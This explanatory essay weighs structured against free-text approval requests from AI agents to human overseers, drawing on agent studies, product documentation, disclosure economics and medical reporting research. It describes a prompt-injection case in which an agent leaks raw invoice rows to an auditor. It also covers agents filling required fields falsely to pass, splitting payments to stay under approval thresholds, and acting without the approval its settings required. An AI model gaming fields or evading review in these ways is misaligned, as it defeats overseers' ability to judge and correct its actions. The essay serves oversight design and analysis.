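# Should AI agents ask overseers for help in structured or free-text form?

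## What agents ask, in what form, and how to tell whether a review was accurate

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as sending email, editing files or running commands. Many agents sometimes stop and send a request to an overseer, the person who decides whether the agent may go on or who supplies something it does not know. A structured request consists of fixed, labelled fields, often with a limited set of permitted values. A free-text request is a message in ordinary sentences with no required parts. A mixed request has both fixed fields and a space for free text.

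Few researchers have directly tested which of these forms lets the overseer of an AI agent judge more accurately. Medicine has a much longer record, because clinicians have for decades sent prescriptions through software that has both structured fields and comment boxes, and have responded to its warnings by picking a reason from a list or typing one. Evidence from medicine or from AI agents is easy to misread, because requests that differ in form usually differ in other ways too.

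### Permission and missing information

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios for testing when an agent should check with its user, distinguishes between stopping to ask for permission and stopping to ask for a fact. "May I permanently delete this file?" is a request for permission, while "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" is a request for a fact. An agent may need permission even when it knows every relevant fact, and it may not know which file the user meant even when it has full permission to tidy the folder.

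Requests for permission and questions about missing facts need different answers, so the distinction matters when choosing a form. Pochampally ran agents in a test environment with simulated tools and replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever an agent ended its turn with a question. Across 227 continuations from eight models, that reply settled simple permission questions 97.5% of the time, but it worked far less reliably when the agent had asked for more than permission. A screen with only "Allow" and "Reject" buttons has the same defect, since it lets an overseer answer a request for permission but not supply a missing fact.

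### One request in three forms

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much an overseer's judgment can depend on what a request contains. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing instructions planted by an attacker (a technique called prompt injection). It copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent may use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. But the email would break the user's rule, and an overseer can see this only by connecting the file's contents with the restriction at the start of the task.

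As free text, the request might read:

> I have reconciled the supplier invoices and the totals agree with the ledger. May I email the report (report.csv) to the auditor?

As a structured request, it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Send email |
| Recipient | External auditor (approved contact) |
| Attachment | report.csv |
| Reversible | No |
| Your answer | Allow once / Reject |

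A mixed request could keep those fields and add a note from the agent:

> The file has the totals first and then the invoice rows behind them, in case the auditor wants to trace a difference.

The table is the most legible of the three, meaning that a reader can most easily see what the agent proposes and check it. The recipient and the attachment appear in the same place every time. But the table loses context, because the form has no place for a fact that bears on the decision. A form can also lose context by separating a fact from the thing it explains. The free-text version omits the same fact as the table, although the agent could have included it there.

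Only the mixed request gives the overseer a fair chance of catching the problem, because its note contains a fact that the other two versions lack, not because it mixes formats. A field reading "Contents: 12 totals, 412 invoice rows" would have exposed the problem just as well, and perhaps faster.

"Structured or free text" therefore combines at least four choices that a designer can make separately. Two of them are how much information the overseer gets and how the designer arranges it. Hossain and colleagues built four approval screens that vary these two independently. The first has a short description of the action. The second adds the exact arguments the agent will pass to the tool, and the third adds the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log of events. The fourth has the same facts as the third, but it places the user's restriction at the top and states the combined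 effect just above the decision buttons: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Comparing the first screen with the third measures the effect of more information, but only comparing the third with the fourth measures the effect of arrangement.

That sentence about the attachment is ordinary prose, but software assembled it from a record of what the agent had done. Whether the agent or software writes the request is therefore a separate choice from whether the overseer reads sentences or fields. The choice matters because a planted instruction that steers an agent's actions may also steer its description of them. Fields give no protection against this if the agent fills them in. Suppose a form has a required "Type of content" field that accepts only "summary totals". An agent could enter "summary totals" and pass, whatever the content was. Filling in a field to pass the form rather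 than to report the truth is called field gaming.

Recorded evidence also has weaknesses. The tracking software in Hossain and colleagues' design treats a new file as a descendant of everything the agent read in order to write it, whether or not the agent copied any of it. This rule is cautious, but it would mark even a file containing only totals as a descendant of the raw invoices. Software can also record a recipient and a file name far more easily than a purpose, so an overseer may have only the agent's own account of the purpose.

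The remaining choice is what form the overseer's answer takes. An overseer who notices the invoice rows probably wants to reply "send the totals without the rows". With only approve and reject buttons, the overseer can only reject the request, and the agent has to guess why.

An experiment that compares a bare sentence with a detailed form changes several of these things at once. If the form performs better, the extra facts in it may be the cause. The medical evidence has the same problem, because a hospital that replaces free text with fields often changes the available information and the permitted answers at the same time.

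### Two rates, and why both are necessary

For permission requests, Hossain and colleagues measure accuracy with two rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of requests approved among those the overseer should refuse, and the legitimate approval rate is the share approved among those the overseer should approve. A good review process has a low unsafe rate and a high legitimate rate. They use both because a screen can lower the unsafe rate simply by making people reject everything.

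The table shows this calculation for four hypothetical overseers. Its last two columns give the share of all decisions that are correct when half of the requests are unsafe and when 5% are.

| Overseer | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Correct, half unsafe | Correct, 5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 95% |
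| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads, and errs on one in ten of each kind | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An overseer can get a perfect score on unsafe requests by refusing everything, or on legitimate requests by approving everything, without reading any of them. Subtracting the approval rate for unsafe requests from the approval rate for legitimate ones reveals both strategies, because the result is zero for anyone whose decisions do not depend on the request. The overseer who reads the requests scores 80 points.

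Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates because it changes with the share of requests that are unsafe, even when the overseer's behaviour stays the same. If *p* is that share, *U* the unsafe approval rate and *L* the legitimate approval rate, accuracy is *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*L*. When only 5% of requests are unsafe, the person who approves everything scores 95% and the careful reader 90%, even though the first lets every harmful action through. Hossain and colleagues gave each participant six harmless and six malicious requests, which is sensible for an experiment, but a user whose agent asks permission all day will presumably see a much smaller share of malicious ones.

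Both rates also depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Three computer-science students independently labelled Pochampally's scenarios, choosing for each whether the agent should act, ask permission, request a fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 of the 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and reached no majority on the other seven. They were judging what an agent should do, not what an overseer should approve, but the same disagreement would make any approval rate harder to interpret. The rates are most meaningful where the user has set a rule, such as "summary totals only".

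An unsafe approval is an instance of overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Reviewers may make this mistake because they didn't read or because they misunderstood what they read. The rate of unsafe approvals alone can't distinguish these causes, which is one reason Hossain and colleagues also tested comprehension and recorded decision times. Neither rate applies when the agent asks for missing information. The natural test then is whether the agent does what the user meant once it has the answer.

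### How current products ask

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) walked through five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They started each agent in a clean environment, granted a few permissions where the product had any to grant (access to a Gmail account made for the study, or to a local folder), and set tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permissions and checked whether the withdrawal had worked.

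Four of the five agents ask the user to make decisions at least some of the time, and all four have the user choose permissions from a fixed list. The Claude chatbot lets the user set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking even when the setting was "Needs approval", and the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's developer. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission and gave the user no way to approve anything in advance. The researchers found no permissions to set in agent mode, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely. Codex has an automated reviewer that is off by default and covers every tool in the session once the user turns it on.

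They could see these closed products only from outside, and they did not test whether users judged the requests well. Their walkthrough does show that the two accuracy rates are incomplete. Both count only what reaches a person, so both leave out an email draft that software approves silently.

Most permission requests in developers' documentation mix structured and free-text parts. In OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, which describes how other programs connect to Codex, a request to run a command can include the command, the folder in which it will run and a reason. All three are optional, although Codex displays the pending command separately beforehand. The overseer chooses from a fixed list of answers: accept, accept for the whole session, decline, cancel, or accept together with a change to the rules on commands.

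According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, Claude's request to run a command has one field for the command and another for a description of it. Claude writes both, but only the command runs, so an overseer who reads only the description is relying on a paraphrase. Anthropic also lets developers give the overseer the option to edit the command before it runs, or to refuse it and send Claude a written explanation. Either option would help the overseer in the auditor case, who could swap the attachment or ask for a new file.

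The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs in which people use them, barely specifies how much of a permission request should be structured fields and how much should be prose. Its *Tool Calls* requires a title and at least one answer option, but makes both the written description and the structured record of the operation optional. One agent could therefore send a full record and another a single line with buttons, and both would comply. The options don't have to include a way to say no, and a sample request to run a test suite lists only "Allow once".

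Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* is clearer about who writes the request. When an agent's code calls a tool that needs approval, Cloudflare's software records the pending method and its arguments and pauses before the tool runs. Cloudflare advises developers to show users all the arguments. In the auditor example, this would guarantee that the user sees the actual recipient and file name, but it would not reveal what the file contains unless the contents were also among the arguments.

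Agents now ask for missing information in fairly similar ways, usually with a short set of multiple-choice questions. Claude can ask users one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each, and the developer can add an "Other" choice that accepts typed text. Gemini CLI's *Ask User Tool* also allows one to four questions, and each can be multiple choice, free text or yes/no. OpenClaw's *Ask user* allows up to three questions. The agent puts its recommended option first with the label "(Recommended)", and the software always adds a free-text "Other". If nobody answers within the default timeout of 15 minutes, the agent continues with its best judgment. OpenClaw's developers tell the agent not to use this tool to ask whether it may proceed, which separates questions from permissions much as Pochampally does.

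The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, has a more general form. Its *Elicitation* (2026) lets the server behind a tool ask the user for information with a plain-language message and a flat list of fields, each holding text, a number, a yes/no value or a choice from a list. The user can accept, decline or cancel. Fields can have default values, and programs that support defaults should fill them in beforehand, so a user can submit a complete form without considering any of it. The Agent Client Protocol has adopted a version of this form for agents' own questions and keeps it separate from permission requests.

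In the auditor example, the agent could usefully have asked at the start whether "summary totals" meant one figure for the year or one for each supplier. Multiple choice suits this question well if the agent has thought of the right options. If the user wanted totals by quarter, they would need a free-text answer to say so.

Some designers think agents need much more structure than this. In *AgentClick*, Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) argue that users struggle to find what needs their attention in a text terminal because it mixes an agent's reasoning, tool logs and proposals in one stream. They built separate browser screens for reviewing emails, plans and code, and support the design with three demonstrations. In one, a user had Claude rewrite a paragraph of an email in a lighter tone. The demonstrations show that the screens work, but the researchers ran no controlled study with users, so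 whether people catch more bad proposals this way remains untested.

### Two parallels from medicine

Clinicians enter prescriptions, tests and other orders in software called computerized provider order entry (CPOE). Clinical decision support is software that warns or advises clinicians, often through an alert while they are entering an order. Each parallels an agent's request.

A prescriber's order resembles an agent's proposal. The prescriber fills in fields for the drug, dose, route and frequency, and can usually add a free-text comment, so the order is a mixed request. Before the patient gets the drug, a pharmacist has to work out what the prescriber intends, notice any contradiction between a field and the comment, and decide whether to approve the order.

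The parallel is weak in several places. A pharmacist is a specialist who compares the order with professional standards and often with the patient's record. An agent's overseer is often the person who set the task, who has no training in review but knows better than anyone what the task was for. Prescribing also has a fairly closed vocabulary, with known drugs and usual dose ranges, whereas an agent may propose an action that no form designer foresaw. Prescriptions are therefore probably well suited to fields, and any benefit there may shrink when requests are more varied. An agent may also make a mistake because it is following an attacker's instructions, which is not normally the case for a prescriber.

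An alert resembles an agent's interruption because it reaches a clinician in the middle of other work and calls for a quick decision, often with a small set of permitted answers. The clinician can change the order or override the alert by going ahead against its advice. Many systems then prompt for an override reason, which the clinician picks from a list or types.

An alert, however, objects to the clinician's own plan, while an agent asks the overseer to let the agent's plan proceed. A hasty click lets the action go ahead in both cases, but overriding an alert is often the right decision because the clinician may know something about the patient that the alert's rule leaves out. A high override rate therefore doesn't measure error unless someone has judged which alerts deserved attention. Alerts also typically repeat a message that someone wrote in advance, while an agent writes each request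 anew. Finally, the clinician fills in the override reason, whereas the agent supplies the justification in a permission request. Override reasons are therefore direct evidence of how busy people treat a required field, but only indirect evidence of how a language model would.

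## What theory predicts about attention, lost context and gaming

An overseer who answers many requests a day has little time for each one and may read only part of it. In theory, a form helps because each fact has a fixed place, so the overseer spends less time searching. Omissions are also easier to notice, because an empty box beside "Contents" is more visible than a sentence missing from a paragraph. If these premises hold, and the form has a box for the fact that decides the case, overseers should catch more unsafe requests with a form than with a paragraph.

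Because attention is limited, it also matters who chooses the facts. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has *N* pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only *k* of them. The salesman can conceal data but can't misreport it. Milgrom proved that in one equilibrium the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable facts. The buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one, but still doesn't learn what the unreported facts are. The free-text request about the auditor's file was similarly selective, since it mentioned the ledger but not the invoice rows. With a form, the designer rather than the agent chooses the facts, and does so in advance.

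The argument for free text is that designers write a form before they know which requests it will have to describe, so some requests will depend on a fact that has no box. The agent may know that fact and could state it in free text. Clinicians make this complaint about their software. In *Understanding the perceived role of electronic health records and workflow fragmentation*, a study of emergency departments, checkboxes gave an inadequate picture of the patient, so clinicians also typed free text to supply the context, and found the extra work redundant. Two of the intensive-care staff interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators of the Use of Computerized Critical Care Information Systems* thought some categories were too narrow, and interviewees suggested a text box for describing secretions such as saliva and blood. These complaints are about documentation, and neither study shows that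 a checkbox led anyone to misjudge a case.

Each argument relies on a premise that could easily be false. Fields help only if the designer foresaw the decisive fact, and free text helps only if the agent recognises that the fact matters and is willing to write it down.

### Why fields cannot add information

Information theory sets a limit on what any form can do. Let *S* be whether the proposed action is safe, *X* everything available about the situation, and *f* the rule that turns the situation into entries on a form. The data-processing inequality is then

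*I*(*S*; *f*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the completed form contains at most as much information about whether the action is safe as the situation did. Anyone who had *X* could fill in the form themselves, so the form can't tell them anything new. The two sides are equal only if the fields keep everything in *X* that bears on safety.

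The same limit applies to a paragraph of prose, which is also something the agent makes out of *X*. It applies again when the overseer turns the message *M* into a decision *D*:

*I*(*S*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*)

So information can disappear when the agent writes and again when the overseer reads. A form that contains less than a full written account can still lead to better decisions, but only if the overseer absorbs more from it than from the full account. Milgrom similarly argues that, without extra assumptions, a signal's form is "theoretically irrelevant to its ability to convey information". Limited attention is one such assumption.

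The inequality compares messages made from the same *X*. A field for the number of rows in an attachment might prompt an agent to open the file and count them, which adds a fact to *X*. An instruction to count the rows and report the number in a sentence would add the same fact.

An invented example shows how the two losses trade off. An overseer receives 100 requests with identical fields. Ten are unsafe, for a reason that only the context reveals, so the overseer approves everything and makes 10 errors. If the agent instead writes free text that includes the context, the overseer catches 60% of the unsafe requests but wrongly refuses 5% of the safe ones. If the form gains a field that states the decisive fact and links to the evidence for it, such as the relevant rows of a file, the overseer catches 80% and wrongly refuses the same 5%.

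| Request (invented figures) | Unsafe requests approved, of 10 | Safe requests refused, of 90 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical fields, all approved | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Free text with the context | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Fields linked to the evidence | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Knowing exactly which requests are unsafe would provide 0.47 bits of information per request here. The identical fields provide none of this information. The free text may contain all of it, but the overseer's decisions recover only 0.13 bits from it, compared with 0.21 bits from the linked fields.

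Free text does only slightly better than approving everything, and it loses that lead if the overseer refuses more than 6.7% of safe requests. But the total counts a leaked invoice and a needless refusal as equally bad. If an unsafe approval is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the three rows score 100, 44.5 and 24.5, and reading the context is clearly worthwhile.

The linked fields do better partly because of the example's assumption that they cover every unsafe request. Suppose instead that the form has a field for the decisive fact in only some unsafe requests. The rest look exactly like safe requests, so the overseer refuses them at the same 5% rate. The form then has to cover at least 73% of unsafe requests to catch more than 60% of them. That coverage is more realistic for prescriptions, which have a fairly fixed vocabulary, than for an agent's requests.

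### Why a sender might reveal bad news

So far we have treated the agent as a neutral source of facts. Economists have studied senders who want a particular answer, and their results depend more on whether the reader can check the message than on its form.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box holding between zero and 100 apples. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but may not lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Buyers should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by stating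 the true number, even when it is low. Milgrom reached the same result for the salesman whose buyer can take in all the data and can tell when some of it is missing.

Applied to a request, this is the strongest form of the "visible blank" argument. If overseers treat an empty "Contents" box as a sign of something bad, an agent with a harmless file has a reason to fill it in. Only agents with something to hide then leave it blank, so the overseers' suspicion is justified.

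None of this works if the overseer can't check the entry. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows more than the receiver, can say anything, and wants a somewhat different decision. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The message is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

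A small version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how coarse the message can be. Suppose an action's safety lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants to give the agent freedom equal to the action's safety, the agent wants 0.1 more, and each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the freedom granted and the freedom it wanted. The agent can then credibly convey only whether safety is below or above 0.3. The overseer grants 0.15 if told "below" and 0.65 if told "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. An agent whose action has a safety of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two grants, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the agent wanted 0.25 more freedom than the overseer wanted to give, no message would convey anything.

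Replacing the agent's sentence with a safety score from 1 to 10 would not help, because the agent would have the same reason to exaggerate and the overseer could still rely on only two grades. An agent that wants every request approved would fill in a yes-or-no field the same way each time, so the overseer would learn nothing from it.

People are more honest than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested the model in the laboratory. As predicted, senders conveyed less information when their interests diverged from the receivers', but their messages were still consistently more informative than the theory implied. Language models might be more or less honest than these volunteers, so researchers have to test them directly.

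Most real entries fall between fully verifiable claims and pure talk, because a reader can check some of them some of the time. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this middle ground with a sender who can lie but is deterred by, for instance, random audits or the effort of falsifying records. Nearly every sender in this model exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a sender who told the plain truth would seem worse than they are. The best senders, and some who are not quite as good, all make the same top claims, however strong the deterrent. If a form has a "Risk" field that somebody occasionally audits, we would therefore expect many entries to read "low" even when the actual risks differ.

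Kartik's model also covers a sender who submits both a report that is hard to falsify and an explanation that takes no effort to falsify, as a company does when it publishes its earnings and comments on them. A request that mixes fields with free text is similar if the overseer can check the fields. An earlier version, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004), found that as misreporting becomes easier, the exchange comes arbitrarily close to pure talk. Adding fields to a note therefore makes little difference if nobody can check them.

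### When a required field helps, and when it is an empty declaration

The apple seller reveals everything because buyers know that the seller has counted the apples and because a false label would be discovered. When an agent asks for help, the overseer may not know what information the agent has, or a false statement in the request may go undetected.

An agent may leave a field blank because it doesn't know what is in a file. Suppose 10% of attachments contain private data, and the agent has looked inside only half of them. It fills in the field when it has found no private data and otherwise leaves it blank. Out of 100 requests, 50 will have blanks because the agent didn't look, and five of those will involve private data. Another five will have blanks because the agent looked and found private data. A blank then means an 18% chance of private data, up from 10%, whereas the apple argument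 implies 100%. If the agent had looked inside 95% of the files, the chance would be 69%. Designers can therefore make blanks more informative by having software open every attachment first.

If a sender gains *G* from approval, loses *L* when caught, and a check catches a false entry with probability *d*, lying benefits the sender on average whenever (1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*, or *d* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). When the loss is four times the gain, checks must catch at least one lie in five to remove the incentive. This calculation fits people better than AI agents. A fine deters a company, but an agent will respond to a penalty only if its training or instructions make it do so, and an agent following an attacker's planted instructions may not respond at all. Comparing the entry with the actual file before the overseer sees it is safer, because that blocks the false entry whatever the agent is trying to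 do.

An entry must also be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts a doctor who lists their medical school, class rank and number of malpractice suits with one who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Similarly, an agent's answer to "How many rows contain an invoice number?" is easier to check than its answer to "Is this action safe?"

| Overseer knows the agent has the fact | False entries are detectable | Expected effect of requiring the field |
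|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bad news comes out, and a refusal to answer is a strong warning |
| No | Yes | Entries are reliable, but "unknown" may be honest |
| Yes | No | Entries are informative only as far as the agent shares the overseer's aims |
| No | No | As above, and the agent may also guess in order to complete the form |

In the last two rows, the field can become an empty declaration that looks the same on safe and unsafe requests. A clinician's override reason often belongs in the third row because the clinician has a reason but the software usually can't check it.

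Under the conditions in the first row, nobody needs to make the field compulsory, just as the seller labels the apples without any law because buyers are suspicious of unlabelled boxes. A compulsory field is useful when overseers are so busy that they would approve a request without noticing the gap. But if the form rejects blanks and doesn't permit "unknown" as an answer, an agent that doesn't know has to invent something. Default values are worse still, because the overseer can't see that the agent left the field blank.

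### What forms break up and leave out

A form can contain every relevant fact and still mislead. Ash, Berg and Coiera argued this in *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (2004), drawing on their qualitative studies of hospital systems in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. They had seen software cause errors as well as prevent them, and they partly blamed its requirement for structured, complete entries. When a case is split across many boxes and screens, both the clinician who enters it and the colleague who reads it can lose their overview of the patient. In the auditor example, a form might list the user's instruction on one screen, the files the agent read on another and the attachment on a third. The form would include all the facts, but no single screen would show that anything was wrong. These studies show that such errors happen, but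 not how often.

Larry Weed, the physician who devised a medical record organised as a list of the patient's problems, answered this objection in 1968. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Putting the "A" Back in SOAP Notes* quotes his reply that if a clinician analyses each finding completely, "integration of related ones is an automatic byproduct". That may be true of a clinician with time for a complete analysis, but it is a poor defence of forms for busy overseers, because the main argument for fields was that such readers don't analyse everything. A better answer is to integrate the information for them, as Hossain and colleagues do on the screen that states an action's combined effect just above the buttons.

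Forms can also replace a conversation. In *The Health IT Paradox*, published in Time, a doctor describes an X-ray case in which standardised, reliable exchange of information removed a discussion that could have improved the patient's care. The doctor still opposes scaling the systems back, because many patients need complete records quickly.

The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State*, applied the word "legibility" to whole societies. Officials fitted complicated local customs, such as naming and landholding, to a standard grid that a central office could record and monitor. Scott's essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an online symposium on the book, uses forestry to show what is lost in such a grid. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, officials came to see the forest as an annual yield of saleable timber, leaving out the fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and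 nearly all the wildlife. Foresters then replanted to suit that measure, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Yields were good for almost a century, until the soil the old forest had built up was exhausted.

The essay also describes a kind of gaming that the disclosure models leave out. France once taxed houses by their number of windows and doors, which an assessor could count from outside. Owners could hardly misreport the number, so people built houses with fewer openings, which damaged rural health for more than a century. A field can be fully checkable and still measure the wrong thing. If an agent needs approval only for payments above $100, it could split a $900 payment into nine $100 payments and report each one truthfully.

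Scott's own examples also support standard fields. People in several Connecticut towns call their local road to Durham "the Durham Road", which works well for them. But if someone bleeding after a crash gives that name to an ambulance dispatcher, the dispatcher has to ask which Durham Road, and saying "Route 77" would save time. The economist Donald Boudreaux, replying in the symposium, accepts that standard names lose local knowledge but says they let far more people coordinate. Another economist, Brad DeLong, adds that obscurity can protect the wrong people. The sixth-century emperor Justinian could not clearly see what was happening in the countryside, and great landlords hired away imperial soldiers as private enforcers.

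Scott concedes that an outsider who can't read a community's customs needs a "local tracker" as a guide, and that the tracker can manipulate anyone who has no independent source. An overseer who relies on an agent's own prose is in much the same position. An overseer who set the task does know what "summary totals only" was supposed to mean, but hasn't seen what the agent read, copied and attached over the past hour. Standard, checkable fields are most useful for reporting those actions.

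## Experiments that give readers the same facts in different forms

One argument for fields is that busy readers take in more from them than from a paragraph. Several researchers have tested this with radiology reports, giving people the same facts in both forms. A radiologist examines a scan and writes a report, which another doctor uses to decide on treatment. Radiologists have traditionally dictated these reports as prose, but some hospitals now use templates with fixed headings or menus of standard phrases.

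### Looking facts up and remembering them

In *Free Text Versus Structured Format*, Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck (2005) expected people to read structured reports faster. They took 12 free-text reports on abdominal ultrasound, abdominal CT and head CT from their department's archive and wrote a structured version of each with the same information. Sixteen senior medical students each read six of the reports as free text and the other six in structured form, and answered 10 multiple-choice questions on each. The students could look back at the report at any time.

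The format made no significant difference to the students' scores, reading times or correct answers per minute. According to AuntMinnie's *Format no factor in report efficiency*, the students averaged 8.35 correct answers out of 10 and took just under six minutes per report. The experiment had only 16 participants, but the spread of the results suggests that any effect was fairly small. If we treat the 192 readings as independent, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 correct answers or 44 seconds per report. It could therefore have missed a saving of 20 seconds per report, which would matter to an overseer who handles many requests a day.

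Even so, 11 of the 15 students who filled in a questionnaire afterwards preferred a structured report, and three preferred a narrative. But eight wanted the radiologist to express uncertainty in words, and only two wanted a numerical scale.

Practising doctors did no better with structure either. *Influence of radiology report format on reading time and comprehension* (Krupinski, Hall and colleagues, 2012) tested 10 radiologists and 10 internal-medicine doctors on three reports, each available as free text, organised by organ or ordered by clinical importance. *One-size-fits-all radiology reports may not please everyone* (Ridley) reports that the versions contained the same information and differed in length by only about 10%. Format had no significant effect on reading time or on the answers to 10 true-or-false questions. The study did find that radiologists scored higher than internal-medicine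 doctors, and that doctors still in specialist training read each report about 21 seconds faster than senior ones. With so few reports and readers, though, it could easily have missed a modest effect of format.

Readers did better with structured reports in a later survey. Bryan Buckley's group in Dublin had 148 clinicians and medical students read four invented reports and answer multiple-choice questions about them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports*, participants recalled 82.7% of the critical findings in structured reports and 65.1% of those in unstructured ones. They chose the correct diagnosis 93.8% of the time after a structured report and 81.9% after an unstructured one.

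The disagreement may come from whether readers had to rely on memory. The survey's welcome page, *Structured Radiology Reporting*, warned readers that they could not return to a report after clicking "next". Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck's students looked back at each report about 11 to 13 times while answering 10 questions. When readers can look back, a badly organised report takes them a few more seconds to search. Readers who have to answer from memory cannot go back for what they missed, and headings may help them notice and remember more.

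There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. Krupinski and colleagues timed the reading separately from the questions, so their readers may also have answered from memory, yet format made no difference. More seriously, Buckley's group never presented the same facts in both forms. The heart and abdominal CT reports were always unstructured, and the brain MRI and chest CT reports were always structured. Readers did worst on the heart report, where only 51% identified both critical findings. One of those findings was a lung nodule, which is presumably easy to overlook in a report on the heart, whatever its format. Buckley concluded that structure helps more with complex scans, but this design can't separate the effect of format from the difficulty of the case.

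An approval screen normally stays open while the overseer decides, so Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck's experiment is the closer parallel. Memory matters more when an overseer has to connect a request with something no longer on the screen, such as an instruction they gave an hour earlier.

### When readers have to make a decision

All these readers had to find or recall facts that the report stated outright. The overseer in the auditor example has to combine facts, and format can matter much more for that.

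Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, ran a randomised trial with 874 doctors and an invented disease called Green syndrome. A patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, and then a blood test comes back positive. The test is positive in 60% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 90% of people who don't (its specificity). The doctors had to give the new probability of disease and choose whether to treat the patient, not treat her or order a brain biopsy. The correct probability is

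(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%

Every doctor received a short text with the test's sensitivity and specificity, and three of the four groups also got a picture. One group got a nomogram, a set of scales across which the reader draws a straight line to the answer. Another got a plot for converting the probability of disease before the test into the probability after it. The third got a tree that divided 1,000 similar patients by whether they had the disease and how they tested.

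| Presentation | Gave the correct probability | Chose to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.8% | 55.7% |
| Text and nomogram | 25.8% | 57.7% |
| Text and probability plot | 39.9% | 65.1% |
| Text and tree of 1,000 patients | 35.3% | 64.3% |

The text alone contained everything a doctor needed, yet adding the plot more than tripled the share of correct answers. Even so, 60% of doctors with the plot failed to give the right figure. In the tree group, 84% correctly identified that 300 patients with the disease had tested positive, but fewer than half that many gave the right probability. To calculate it, they had to add the 50 healthy patients who had also tested positive and then divide 300 by 350.

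A designer who wants readers to know that the answer is 86% should therefore print "86%". The equivalent in a permission request is to state the action's combined effect, as one of Hossain and colleagues' approval screens does.

Doctors who saw the plot were also more likely to treat the patient. That difference disappeared once Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for each doctor's probability estimate, so the plot probably changed decisions by changing estimates. The disease was fictional and the researchers set no correct choice of treatment, so we know the format changed decisions but not whether it improved them.

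In *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions*, Elting, Martin and colleagues (1999) showed 34 physicians early results from hypothetical clinical trials as tables, pie charts, bar graphs or icons, and asked whether they would stop the trial for an unplanned analysis. Physicians who saw tables were neither the most nor the least accurate. The study was too small for comparisons between pairs of displays to show which was best.

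Two experiments in neonatal intensive care compared prose with the graphs staff used every day. In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) gave 40 doctors and nurses records of babies' heart rate, oxygen, temperature and other measurements, half as graphs and half as summaries written by experts. Staff chose from 18 possible actions and picked more of the appropriate ones after reading the summaries.

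van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, repeated the experiment with 35 staff and 24 new records, each about 45 minutes long, and added summaries written by a computer program. They scored each response by taking the share of appropriate actions that the person selected and subtracting the share of inappropriate ones, so a perfect response scored 1. The averages were 0.39 for expert text, 0.34 for computer text and 0.33 for graphs. Expert text significantly outperformed graphs in a direct comparison, although the test of all three formats together narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). Staff took about as long to choose an action in every format.

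The expert summaries differed from the graphs in content as well as form, so this comparison doesn't show that prose is better than graphs. The experts left out false readings, such as the sudden drop to zero when a probe falls off a baby, and kept only the obvious changes. The same three clinicians also decided which actions counted as appropriate. They tried to keep clinical interpretation out of the summaries, and a computer scientist checked for it, but they may still have emphasised the changes they thought called for action.

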